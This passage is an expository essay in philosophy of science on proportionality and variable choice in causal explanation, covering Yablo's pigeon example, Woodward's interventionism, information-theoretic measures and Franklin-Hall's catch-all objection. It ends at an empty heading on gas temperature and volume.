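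Marc Lange objected in 2015 that Batterman and Rice still rely on common features. The lattice gas and water both conserve momentum, for example, and the critical exponent depends on features such as the number of spatial dimensions. If the systems behaved alike only because they shared such features, the features would seem to explain the similarity. Lange also pointed out that belonging to the same class is symmetrical. If the model explains how water flows because they belong to the same class, water should also explain how the model behaves, but we do not normally think it does.

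A defender can answer the second objection by saying that the model helps to explain why a whole class of systems, including water and the model itself, behaves alike. It is not supposed to explain the behaviour of water in one pipe. The first objection is harder to answer, because the proof that some details are irrelevant works only for systems that share certain other features. But Batterman and Rice are right that listing those features is not enough. Someone who knows that water and the lattice gas both conserve momentum may still wonder why the shape of the molecules makes no difference to the flow.

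Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions. One is why water flows fastest in the middle of a particular pipe. A mechanist can answer that the walls hold back the nearest layer of water, which slows the next layer, and so on. The other is why very different fluids all flow this way, which describing one of them in more detail will not explain. Craver and Kaplan could treat the second question as just another contrast, but to answer it they would have to compare many possible systems, most of which are not parts of the mechanism in the pipe.

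## Proportionality between cause and effect

Strevens's procedure loosens the description of an event's causes as far as it can while the event still follows. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo had proposed a similar standard for single causes. He held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should include the detail that matters to the effect and no more. His example is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thinks she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet.

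### Yablo's conditions

Scarlet is a specific form of red, and red is a specific form of being coloured. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out the conditions that Yablo gave in 1997 for choosing between such properties:

- A general property screens off a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred had the general property been present without the specific one.
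- A property is enough for the effect if it screens off all of its own more specific forms.
- The effect requires a property if no more general property screens it off.
- A cause is proportional if it is enough for the effect and the effect requires it.

If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet, and her pecking does not require scarlet. If the target had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so being coloured is not enough. Of the three properties, only red is both required and enough for her pecking.

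Yablo used the same reasoning to defend mental causes against exclusion arguments such as Kim's. In one example, a rat turns left while brain state p₁ realizes its memory of the platform. The rat would also have turned left if another state, p₂, had realized the same memory. The memory therefore screens off p₁, and on Yablo's view the memory caused the turn and p₁ did not. But p₁ was still sufficient for the turn, and Kim's third premise is about sufficiency, so Yablo's supporters also have to reject that premise.

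Proportionality also helps with McDermott's case of the man who sets off a bomb with his left hand because a dog has bitten his right. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024) reports Neil McDonnell's diagnosis that the bite causes the man to press the button with his left hand, but the explosion depends only on his pressing it, not on which hand he uses. Pressing it with his left hand is too specific to cause the explosion, so no chain of causes connects the bite to the explosion.

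Making proportionality a condition for causation seems to rule out obvious causes. Thomas Bontly's example is Socrates, who died from drinking hemlock. Another poison would also have killed him, so drinking poison screens off drinking hemlock, and Yablo's conditions imply that the hemlock did not cause his death. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a causal claim always assumes a limited range of alternatives. If the only alternative was that Socrates took no poison, drinking hemlock made exactly the difference between death and survival. Critics answer that everyone agrees that the hemlock caused his death without knowing what the alternatives were. McDonald thinks that listeners fill them in, as they do in any conversation, by assuming that the speaker has mentioned what is relevant.

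That is plausible for the usual version of the story, but suppose the jailer had offered Socrates a choice between two poisons. Most people would probably still say that the hemlock killed him, even though the other drink was also fatal. It seems better to treat proportionality as a reason for preferring some true causal claims to others, which is how Woodward uses it.

### Woodward's two formulations

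In 2010, Woodward restated proportionality as a relation between variables. In the definition McDonald quotes, the cause should convey accurate information about the conditions under which each value of the effect would occur, and only such information, so that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect.

The variable "red or not" meets both conditions. A variable with a separate value for every shade meets the first but not the second, because changing the target from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to Sophie. Both variables still count as causes on Woodward's definition, since changing the target from cyan to scarlet would make her peck. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) objected that a badly chosen variable can meet the two conditions just as well as "red or not".

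In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulated proportionality to avoid problems with earlier versions. In *Proportionality*, Woodward (2021) summarizes the result as requiring causal claims to avoid two faults. The first is falsity, which is claiming a dependence that does not exist. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" is false in this sense, because she would not peck at a cyan target. The second is omission, which is leaving out a dependence that exists. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits that she also pecks at crimson. Claims can avoid omission to different degrees, and in Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) argues that a claim can be true without being proportional.

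The later version no longer penalizes superfluous values. Kinney and Lombrozo (2021), in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, illustrate this with a light bulb that could be controlled by either a two-position switch or a ten-position dial, with five of the dial's positions turning the bulb on. The dial fails the second condition of the 2010 version, because turning it from one "on" position to another doesn't affect the bulb. Under the later version, the dial does as well as the switch, because a description of what each position does is accurate and complete.

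By the same reasoning, a list of every shade with Sophie's response to each is as good as "red or not". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward accepts this consequence. In his later work, proportionality can permit a coarse variable without requiring one. The two faults he identifies explain why "red" is better than "scarlet" alone, but not why it would be better than the full list.

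### Counting the information

Information theory makes these comparisons exact. Suppose an experimenter shows Sophie four shades equally often: scarlet and crimson, which are red, and cyan and lime, which are not. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four equally likely values has 2 bits. Specifying a target's exact shade therefore takes 2 bits, and specifying whether it is red takes 1. Sophie pecks at half the targets, so her pecking also has an entropy of 1 bit.

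The mutual information between a cause C and an effect E under intervention is the amount by which setting C reduces our uncertainty about E:

I = H(E) − H(E | do(C)).

The last term is the average uncertainty about E that remains once we know which value of C the experimenter chose. In the earlier barometer example, reading an untouched barometer removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about storms, but reading one whose needle the experimenter has nailed at a random position removes none.

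If we know the exact shade, or only whether it is red, we can be certain whether Sophie will peck. Each variable therefore carries 1 bit about her pecking. "Scarlet or not" carries less. If the target is scarlet, she certainly pecks. If it is not, she pecks at one of the three remaining shades, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. This happens three-quarters of the time, so the information is

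1 − 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.31 bits.

| Variable | Bits needed to specify it | Bits it carries about pecking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 2 | 1 |
| Red or not | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.81 | 0.31 |

"Scarlet or not" does badly because it groups crimson with cyan and lime. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* points out that "scarlet" may be too specific, but that the more important fault is that "not scarlet" is too general.

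The exact shade does not lose to "red or not" on information, and no finer variable ever loses to its own coarsening. Because the shade fixes whether the target is red,

I(pecking; shade) = I(pecking; red or not) + I(pecking; shade | red or not).

The last term is the information the shade adds about the effect once we know whether the target is red. It cannot be negative, and here it is zero. Information about the effect therefore gives us no reason to prefer "red" to the exact shade. Preferring "red" requires a further premise, such as that an explanation is worse if it uses 2 bits where 1 would do.

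In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) propose a measure of proportionality that is lower when the cause includes superfluous detail. They divide the information that the cause carries about the effect by the number of bits needed to specify both. "Red or not" scores 1, the highest possible, because its values and the responses match one to one. The exact shade scores 0.5, because it carries 1 bit about the response but specifying both takes 2 bits. "Scarlet or not" scores about 0.21.

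Gebharter and Eronen also measure how specific a cause is, by dividing the same information by the entropy of the effect alone. The exact shade and "red or not" both score 1 on this measure. Depending on the case, a coarse variable can be more proportional than the finer variable on which it supervenes, but it can never be more specific. They take specificity to measure both a cause's influence and how well it answers what-if questions. They conclude that higher-level causes have no influence beyond that of their realizations, and that higher-level explanations can at best equal lower-level ones, apart from practical advantages such as ease of use.

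They seem right about influence. A high proportionality score partly reflects how well we could infer the cause from the effect, and inferring the shade from Sophie's pecking would not give anyone more control over her. Their conclusion about explanation is less secure, because it assumes that irrelevant detail does not make an explanation worse. Strevens would deny that, and the mathematics does not prove him wrong.

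*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* offers another reason for preferring "red". If Sophie's pecking depends on whether the target is red, then changing the target from cyan to scarlet would make her peck. The first claim implies the second but not vice versa, so the claim about red is more informative. However, a list of her responses to all four shades also implies the claim about red, so this is a reason to prefer "red" to claims about some of the shades, but not to the full list.

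Counting bits can also fail to detect irrelevant detail. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* considers the claim that Sophie pecked because she saw a red target and black holes exist. Black holes exist whichever target she sees, so "a red target and black holes" varies exactly as "a red target" does and gets the same score of 1. Yablo's conditions handle this case better because they require us to consider a red target in a world without black holes.

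### Causes that take many values

Sophie either pecks or does not, so the shades are easy to sort into two groups. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that this does not work for quantities. Suppose Y is a function of X, and Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. If a cause must include no more than is necessary for its effect, then X = 3 did not cause Y = 6, because X = 22 would also have produced it. Woodward agrees with them that this conclusion is implausible.

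A thrown ball gives a familiar case. If we ignore air resistance, a ball thrown at speed v and angle θ over level ground travels a distance of

d = (v²/g) sin 2θ.

A projectile launched at 20 m/s lands about 35 metres away whether the launch angle is 30 or 60 degrees. Yablo's conditions seem to favour "the angle was either 30 or 60 degrees" as the cause, but hardly anyone would prefer that to "the angle was 30 degrees". On Woodward's later version of proportionality, the exact angle together with the formula relating angle to distance is perfectly proportional, because it gets every dependence right and leaves none out.

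Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, argues that we can usually separate the two parts of such an explanation. In his example, someone hangs a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds, and the picture falls. Yablo would say the cause was that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock instead gives the actual weight, W = 32, and a rule that the picture falls if W is greater than 20. The weight describes what happened, and the rule describes how falling depends on weight. This explanation is as accurate and complete as one in terms of "over 20 pounds", so Woodward's later version gives no reason to prefer the coarser variable.

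Hitchcock thinks W is the better variable because we can also use it to explain other effects, whereas a variable that fits one effect perfectly can be useless for another. Suppose the owner is also considering a 40-pound hook and cannot lift more than 50 pounds. To cover both hooks and the lifting, we would need four ranges of weight, with boundaries at 20, 40 and 50 pounds. Explaining the cost of posting the picture might require weights to the nearest pound.

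In his reply, Woodward accepts that explaining several effects together can require a finer variable than explaining any one of them. But he points out that some groups of effects require the same amount of detail. In a dilute gas, for example, temperature, pressure and volume are enough to account for one another. He suggests applying proportionality to whole families of variables rather than to one cause and one effect. This answers Hitchcock's point about the picture, but it makes proportionality depend on which effects we want to explain, and too broad a family of effects would lead us back towards the finest description.

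### Chancy causes

Yablo's conditions also assume that an effect either would or would not have occurred, whereas many causes only change its probability. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* extends them by using causal feature learning, a method from machine learning. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed it for problems such as finding what in a digital image makes a self-driving car stop. The method puts two states x₁ and x₂ in the same group exactly when producing either one would give the effect the same probabilities:

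P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂)).

If Sophie pecked at every red shade with probability 0.9 and at every other shade with probability 0.1, the groups would again be "red" and "not red".

Requiring equal probabilities prevents a mistake about averages. Suppose the pigeon pecks at striped targets with probability 0.9, spotted ones with probability 0.3 and plain ones with probability 0.6. An experimenter who compares plain targets with an equal mixture of striped and spotted ones will find no difference, because the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6. Shapiro and Sober used probabilities like these to argue that a coarse variable can make no difference even though the finer one does. But the result depends on the mixture, and an experimenter who used only striped targets would find a large difference. "Patterned" has no single effect on pecking, so we should not use it as one value of a cause.

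However, the requirement is very strict. Suppose instead that Sophie pecks at scarlet with a probability of 0.9, crimson 0.8, cyan 0.2 and lime 0.1. No two shades have the same effect, so the method treats all four as distinct. If the shades are equally likely, the exact shade carries about 0.405 bits of information about whether she pecks, and "red or not" carries about 0.390. "Red or not" therefore keeps 96 per cent of the information and takes half as many bits to specify. Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality score is still higher for "red or not", at about 0.24 against 0.16 for the exact shade. They expect such small differences to be very common among the brain states that realize a mental state, because each effect has many interacting causes. If they are right, a method that allows no loss of information will rarely select a psychological variable.

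Kinney and Lombrozo argue that a good account of causal detail should allow some loss of information. For example, we say that smoking causes lung cancer, although the risk depends on how much someone smokes and perhaps slightly on the brand. Computer scientists call this lossy compression, shortening a description by discarding some of what it contains. Kinney proposed in 2019 that we can judge the loss by asking how much more a decision-maker would pay to learn the finer variable than the coarser one. Someone who will avoid cigarettes whatever the brand would pay nothing extra to learn about brands.

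We can apply this to the four shades. Someone who guesses whether Sophie will peck should guess "yes" for both red shades and "no" for the others. They will be right 85 per cent of the time whether they know the exact shade or only whether it is red, so the extra information is worth nothing to them. But suppose they can make a bet that wins $1 if she pecks and loses $5 if she does not. Betting on every red target earns an average of

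0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = $0.10.

A bettor who knows the shade can bet only on scarlet targets, earning $0.40 each time, or $0.20 averaged over all the red targets. The pigeon is the same in both cases, but the right level of detail depends on the decision.

In reply, Woodward accepts that people often trade proportionality against other goals, but he doubts there is one correct way to do so. He distinguishes widely shared goals, such as finding relations that hold in many situations, from limits on a particular person's time or memory. His own standard is for cases that require no trade-off. This restriction keeps the standard independent of anyone's interests, but it also means that a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to mention the brand of cigarettes.

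### Whether people prefer proportional causes

Psychologists had done little to test these ideas when Woodward's book appeared. Woodward knew of no study that had asked people to compare claims like "red caused her to peck" and "scarlet caused her to peck". The one exception he mentions is Lien and Cheng's experiments in 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgments. He suggested asking people to rate the strength of each claim instead of judging whether it is true, and predicted higher ratings for more proportional claims.

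Other experiments bear on the question less directly. Kinney and Lombrozo describe a 2013 study by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder in which some participants had to explain why items belonged to their categories, while control participants did not have to explain. Those who gave explanations relied more on a single feature that fitted most items than on an awkward combination that fitted all of them. In a 2021 study by Ho and colleagues, participants who had to get past obstacles to reach a goal left irrelevant details out of their mental picture of the surroundings.

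The first study is evidence that people will give up some accuracy for a simpler explanation, but it does not show that they should, since a rule that fits only most of the items is wrong about the rest. The second study is consistent with both Yablo's view and Kinney and Lombrozo's, because leaving out irrelevant details loses nothing that matters to the goal.

Hitchcock adds that it would be hard to test how people represent a cause. Someone who says a picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds may be thinking of a single fact about the picture, or of its actual weight and a separate rule about the hook. Everyday English hardly distinguishes the two, so asking people what caused the fall may not reveal which they have in mind.

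## The objection that any variable can be made to fit

The case for "red" over "scarlet" assumes that nobody offers a stranger variable than either. Interventionists have no rule against strange variables, because Woodward requires only that a variable can take at least two values. Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this freedom leaves them unable to solve the Goldilocks problem of saying why good explanations are fairly abstract but not too abstract.

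She considers three standards. The first is proportionality alone, the second adds a requirement to cover all possible causes, and the third also adds stability, the degree to which a causal relation holds when background conditions change. For each standard, she describes a variable that meets it but gives an explanation no scientist would want.

She limits her argument to explanations with two parts: a claim that one variable causes another, and a statement of the cause's actual value. For example, a car's speed made a difference to whether it crashed on a bend, and the car was going at 50 mph. She excludes explanations that describe a whole network of causes, such as the working parts of an engine. On Woodward's account, these always answer more what-if questions than a description that omits the parts, so a higher-level explanation could never be better.

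### Scarlet or cyan

Suppose that Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red things, has just pecked at a scarlet target. Franklin-Hall considers a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, because "scarlet or not" would group crimson with cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect, as Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality requires. "Red or not" also meets the definition, so the definition gives us no reason to prefer it to the scarlet-cyan variable.

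Counting bits does not help if the experimenter uses only scarlet and cyan targets. The variable then takes 1 bit to specify and carries 1 bit of information about pecking, so it gets the highest possible score for proportionality, just as "red or not" did.

We can construct such a variable for any event that depends on something by pairing the exact value the cause had with any other exact value that would have led to a different result. For the car, we could pair exactly 50 mph with exactly 20 mph, even if any speed above 30 mph would have caused a crash. This assumes that a variable may leave out most of the possible values of what it describes. An interventionist might reply by forbidding such omissions.

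### Every possible cause

Woodward complained that "scarlet" gives too little information about the full range of conditions in which the pigeon pecks. Franklin-Hall turns this complaint into a requirement, which she calls exhaustivity, that the values of the cause should cover every circumstance that could bring about the effect or its absence. "Red or not" is more exhaustive than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out colors such as crimson and lime.

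Suppose that Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. We can then define a variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". This catch-all variable matches her pecking one to one and covers more circumstances than "red or not". It is therefore better by the standard of exhaustivity, although we cannot tell from it which of the four things happened.

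Most effects have several possible causes. A bat or dynamite can break a vase, and whiskey or salmonella can make a person vomit. In another example, rabbits are scarce because the number of foxes rose in the previous season, but a flood, human hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows could also have made them scarce. Exhaustivity favours the explanation that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, and so on, from which an ecologist would not learn what had happened to the rabbits.

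The argument assumes that the list should include everything the laws of physics allow, and that its items can form a single variable. Franklin-Hall considers two ways to avoid the catch-all. One is to contrast a red target with no red target, instead of with a target of another colour. This covers every circumstance, but it falsely implies that Sophie would never peck without a red target. The other is to keep "red or not" and add separate variables for food, tickling and stimulation. Franklin-Hall objects that somebody could build a similar network around "scarlet or cyan", and that once networks are allowed, the most detailed one will always rank highest.

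### Background conditions inside the cause

Stability seems to offer a way to stop at "red". A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from her eyes are working. Food may work only if moving air carries its smell to her. The catch-all needs all these conditions, because any of its causes might be the one that is present. Suppose there is enough light 90 per cent of the time and enough moving air 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The link from red targets to pecking then holds 90 per cent of the time. The link from "red target or food" to pecking is fully reliable only when both conditions hold, which is

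0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time.

Stability therefore favours "red" while exhaustivity favours the catch-all, and some balance between them might pick out a moderately abstract explanation.

Franklin-Hall answers that we need no balance if we write the background conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes

(red target and enough light and working nerves) or (food and moving air) or …

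and its other value is that none of these combinations occurs. This complete catch-all matches pecking one to one and covers every circumstance. No change in the background can disturb the relation, because all the relevant conditions are now part of the cause. Molière mocked doctors who explained that opium makes people sleepy because it has a power to cause sleep. By these standards, Franklin-Hall observes, part of what was wrong with that explanation is that it said too much.

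Interventionists require a cause and its effect to be conceptually independent. This requirement rules out the label "a situation in which Sophie pecks", but not the full list of conditions, which describes light, food and air without mentioning pecking. To exclude the list, interventionists would have to deny that a variable's value can combine any number of unrelated conditions.

### Woodward's reply

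Woodward accepts the objection to his 2010 definition. Under his later version, "scarlet or cyan" is a worse choice of variable than "red or not" because it omits the other shades.

Woodward answers the catch-all by distinguishing variables from their values. One object cannot have two values of the same variable at once. A cannonball, for example, cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg. But someone can show Sophie a red target and tickle her at the same time, or do either without the other. Woodward therefore treats the target's colour, food, tickling and stimulation as separate variables. Four causes that can each be present or absent have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the catch-all puts 15 of them under one value.

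The combinations matter because each cause affects Sophie's pecking through a different mechanism. If someone blindfolds her, the colour of the target stops making a difference to whether she pecks, but tickling still makes a difference. A causal graph with four arrows can represent this by removing one of them. A graph with the catch-all variable has only one arrow, and removing it would also remove the effect of tickling. Separate variables also let a researcher infer which cause was present. If Sophie pecked and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her, the target was red. Woodward concludes that the catch-all omits real dependencies, and so is less proportional than the separate variables.

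This seems a good answer in the rabbit case too. An ecologist can include foxes, floods, hunters and disease as separate variables, and use the records for a particular year to see which changed.

The answer also applies to the complete catch-all, since the light can change while the colour of the target stays the same. But replacing the catch-all with separate variables for light, nerves, moving air and so on produces an ever larger network, and Franklin-Hall warned that the most detailed network would always be preferred. Woodward points out that researchers often have a reason to stop adding variables. In a study of what affects pupils' results, for instance, the effects of further variables eventually become too small to distinguish reliably from zero. He also compares only explanations that somebody can produce. Nobody can list every circumstance in which a pigeon would peck, so the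 complete catch-all is not among them.

Franklin-Hall could object that this makes the choice depend on human limitations, whereas she asked for a reason that does not depend on them. Her complaint about building a network around "scarlet or cyan" is weaker. To cover the other shades, the network would need more colour variables, such as "crimson or lime". One target cannot be both scarlet and crimson, so these would not be separate variables in Woodward's sense.

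Woodward's reply is mainly about why pigeons peck in general. But someone who wants to know why Sophie pecked this morning may not care what tickling would have done, and may still feel the catch-all is a bad answer.

### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends interventionism for explanations of single events. He starts from their purpose, which for an interventionist is to identify interventions that would have changed what happened. Changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, so "red or not" identifies every such intervention that "scarlet or cyan" does, and others.

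The catch-all does not improve on "red or not" in the same way, because each explanation contains information that the other lacks. The catch-all implies that Sophie would not have pecked if there had been no red target, food, tickling or stimulation. But it does not imply that changing the colour alone would have stopped her, because it leaves open whether somebody was also tickling her.

Blanchard therefore narrows exhaustivity. In his version, an explanation improves when it covers more mutually exclusive alternatives, such as other colours of the same target, but not when it adds causes that could occur alongside the original one. This removes the reason to prefer the catch-all to "red" without giving a reason to prefer "red".

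For that, he adds a principle of specificity. An explanation is worse if it presents something as a possible cause when changing it would have made no difference. The catch-all suggests that preventing tickling might have stopped Sophie from pecking, when nobody was tickling her. Similarly, "more foxes or a flood" suggests that better drainage might have saved the rabbits. The principle does not favour "scarlet" over "red", because changing the target to cyan would have stopped the pecking whichever shade of red it was.

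If someone both shows Sophie a red target and tickles her, changing the colour alone will not stop her pecking. Blanchard deals with this much as interventionists deal with backup genes, by asking what changing the colour would have done if nobody had been tickling her.

Populations are harder for him. Suppose rabbits become scarce whenever there are at least 50 foxes, and there are exactly 50. "At least 50 foxes" is true if any group of 50 is present. Removing a fox from the actual group would have saved the rabbits, but adding foxes to complete some other group of 50 would not. By the principle of specificity, naming the actual foxes then seems better than giving their number, but that is far more detail than an ecologist wants.

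Blanchard discusses a similar worry about the phrase "a red stimulus", which could cover a red tile or a red shirt. He replies that the phrase refers to the particular object Sophie saw and describes it as red. He could likewise say that "the fox population" refers to the foxes that were there and describes them as numerous. This is a plausible account of how people talk, but it defends the ecologist's explanation by interpreting her words. It does not show that the number of foxes matters more than which foxes they were.

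Blanchard's principles also exclude the complete catch-all, because it too mentions food and tickling. They do not exclude "a red target, enough light and working nerves", and stability favours this over "a red target" alone. So part of Franklin-Hall's final step still works, because background conditions can be added to the cause. This is less troubling than the catch-all, because everything it mentions was present and removing any of it would have stopped Sophie from pecking.

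### Criteria for choosing variables

Blanchard considers the two replies compatible. Both object to treating things that can vary independently as one variable, so both need a way to tell which things are separate. The possible combinations of values are not enough for this. Suppose that only red targets and tickling make Sophie peck, and define a variable "exactly one", which is true when one of these causes is present without the other. All four combinations of "exactly one" and "tickled" are possible. Even the rule for pecking looks the same as before:

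- Sophie pecks if the target is red or she is tickled.
- Sophie pecks if "exactly one" is true or she is tickled.

The difference shows when one of the causes stops working. If an experimenter numbs Sophie's chin, tickling has no effect and she pecks only at red targets. With the ordinary variables, we simply remove the arrow from tickling to pecking. With the odd variable, her pecking still depends on both "exactly one" and "tickled", because we need both to work out whether the target is red. To tickle her without changing "exactly one", someone would also have to change the target's colour.

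Criteria that refer to interventions can use such differences. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, treats choosing variables as choosing means to an end. Some variables serve the aim of causal explanation better than others, and he thinks which ones do depends on the system, not on the researchers' tastes.

One of his criteria is that a variable should be a clear target for intervention, so that we know what changing it would involve. A related criterion is that changing it should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails. It includes LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which is usually said to lower it. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind increases.

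Another criterion is that we should be able to fix each variable at any of its values, whatever values the others have. This prevents us from splitting one variable into several or merging several into one. Suppose a switch sends a train along either the left or the right track, and both lead to the station. If we use one variable for the position of the switch, the train's arrival does not depend on it. But if we use two variables, "on the left track" and "on the right track", the result changes. When the train is on the right, we can hold "on the left track" at "no" and change "on the right track" to "no", and the train does not arrive. The position of the switch now seems to have caused the arrival. The criterion rules out these two variables because the switch has to send the train one way or the other, so they cannot both be "no".

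Woodward also favours variables that allow stable relations and need few arrows. The table applies these criteria and his later version of proportionality to Franklin-Hall's three variables.

| Criterion | "Scarlet or cyan" | Catch-all | Complete catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the dependence fully | Fails: omits other shades | Fails: hides the separate routes | Fails: hides the separate routes |
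| Clear target for a single intervention | Passes | Fails: turning it off can take four changes | Fails: nobody can list what to change |
| Independent of other variables in the model | Fails alongside other colour variables | Fails alongside "red or not" | Fails alongside all the conditions for one cause, such as a red target, enough light and working nerves |
| Stable relation to pecking | Passes in good light | Does worse than "red or not" | Does best |
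| Few arrows | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No single criterion handles every case. Independence does not rule out the catch-all when the catch-all is the only cause in the model, and when a model contains both the catch-all and "red or not", it gives no basis for choosing which to drop. Stability and a preference for few arrows favor the complete catch-all. An interventionist therefore has to give more weight to clear targets and to representing the dependence fully. That is reasonable if the aim is to know what would happen under interventions, but the criteria do not determine their own weights.

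The criteria, if applied strictly, can also exclude variables that scientists need. Ecologists can reduce the number of foxes with a fence or with poison, but the poison might also kill rabbits, so "number of foxes" is not an entirely clear target. Dong (2022), in *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined when the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying that effect. An ecologist could then presumably keep "number of foxes" and reject the poison as a way of studying its effect on rabbits. That seems better than giving up the variable, though the ecologist must already know that the poison harms rabbits.

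### Natural properties

An older idea is to restrict what a variable can describe. In 1983, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Having a negative charge is natural in this sense, but being either negatively charged or owned by a dentist is not. Franklin-Hall considers requiring explanatory variables to be natural. This requirement would presumably exclude both catch-alls but not "scarlet or cyan", since each shade seems at least as natural as red, so we would still need exhaustivity or something like it.

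The difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. Blanchard cites Barry Loewer, who questions how we could ever know this and what entitles us to think that current science has found the natural properties. We could assume that the natural variables are the ones successful sciences use. Franklin-Hall replies that this is only slightly better than declaring scientists' variables to be the right ones, which would describe their practice without explaining it.

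Appealing to naturalness also risks favouring too low a level. Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, and by that measure the positions of particles are more natural than the number of foxes. Defending the ecologist's explanation would require a separate standard of naturalness for ecology. Interventionists would also lose one attraction of their account, that it needs very little metaphysics. Strevens's cohesion requirement excludes the catch-alls with less metaphysics, since no series of small changes leads from a red target to a tickle, but the requirement has trouble with variables such as fitness.

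### Variables that people can manipulate

John Campbell suggested preferring variables that people can currently manipulate, which he called control variables. We can often change what someone does by talking to them, but we cannot easily do so by adjusting their neurons. On this view, that is a reason to explain their behaviour psychologically. Franklin-Hall credits the proposal with explaining scientists' choice of variables by the tools available to them, rather than by the choice itself.

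If explanations may use only variables that people can actually manipulate, the right level changes with technology. Neuroscientists can now use light to activate chosen cells in a mouse's hippocampus, which nobody could do a few decades ago. It would be strange if the best explanation of how mice remember places had changed when the equipment became available. Astrophysicists also explain the behaviour of stars, which nobody can manipulate.

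The restriction also may not exclude the problem variables. An experimenter can easily swap a scarlet card for a cyan one. The experimenter can also easily turn the catch-all on by tickling Sophie, and off by removing any red target and leaving her alone. The complete catch-all is harder to control, but so are many variables that scientists use.

Woodward gives people's abilities a smaller role. He thinks it makes sense, other things being equal, for researchers to prefer variables they can measure and change, because they can then learn what those variables cause. Some variables are also easier to control than others, often for physical reasons. The pressure of a gas stays steady long enough to measure and adjust with ordinary instruments, unlike most quantities definable from the positions and velocities of its molecules. On this view, a new instrument can give researchers more variables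 to work with without making their earlier explanations worse.

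## When lower-level detail can be ignored

To show that an explanation loses nothing by citing a gas's pressure and leaving out the states of its molecules, we need to know whether the effect would be the same if the molecules changed while the pressure did not. Pressure is easier to measure than the molecules' states, but that does not answer this question. Whether a causal relation would survive changes in its surroundings is a separate question.

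### Stability

Stability is the degree to which a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. Under Woodward's definition, a cause need only make a difference in one set of circumstances, so a causal relation can fail to hold in almost all others.

*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* illustrates this with an imaginary woman called Samantha. Her genes give her dark skin, and she cannot read because she lives in a racist society that denies dark-skinned people an education. With genes for lighter skin, she would have gone to school and learned to read, so her genes count as a cause of her illiteracy. But this relation would disappear if schools admitted everyone, while her genes would still affect her skin pigment.

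Most people would not call these "genes for illiteracy", and the instability of the relation seems a good reason not to. Someone who knew only that the genes cause illiteracy would not know that a change in school policy would break the connection.

The more stable causal relation can be at either the lower or the higher level. Samantha's genes have a more stable effect on her pigment than on her reading. In a gas, by contrast, the relation between temperature, volume and pressure holds for almost any arrangement of the molecules, while the path of a single molecule depends on each of its collisions.

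Nobody can count all the circumstances in which a relation holds, so comparing the stability of two relations usually means giving more weight to normal or important circumstances. This is a weakness of the criterion. Racist schools are normal in Samantha's society, so someone who had never known any others might think the link between her genes and her illiteracy is very stable.

### A definition of conditional irrelevance

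In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward (2018) describes when we may replace a large number of lower-level variables with a few higher-level ones. Let L be the lower-level variables, U the higher-level ones and E the effect. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if three things are true:

- Some intervention on L changes E.
- Some intervention on U changes E.
- Once an intervention has fixed U at a value u, further interventions on L that are consistent with u do not change E.

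Setting the lower-level variables also sets the higher-level ones, so we can write the last requirement as

P(E | do(L = l₁)) = P(E | do(L = l₂))

for any two lower-level states l₁ and l₂ that realize the same value u.

The requirement that L make some difference to E excludes trivial cases. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, gives the example of a football kicked across a park. A spare ball at home has no effect on its path. The molecules in the kicked ball do affect its path, because the ball's position and velocity depend on theirs. But once we fix the position and velocity of the ball's centre of mass, the exact positions of the molecules make no further difference to where it goes.

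Causal feature learning uses the same equality to group shades that have the same effect on a pigeon. However, Woodward's conditional irrelevance does not require the groups to be as large as possible. He claims only that we may use the higher-level variables without losing anything from the explanation, not that an explanation using the lower-level variables would be worse. His later version of proportionality also permits a coarse description without requiring one.

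### Temperature and volume of a gas

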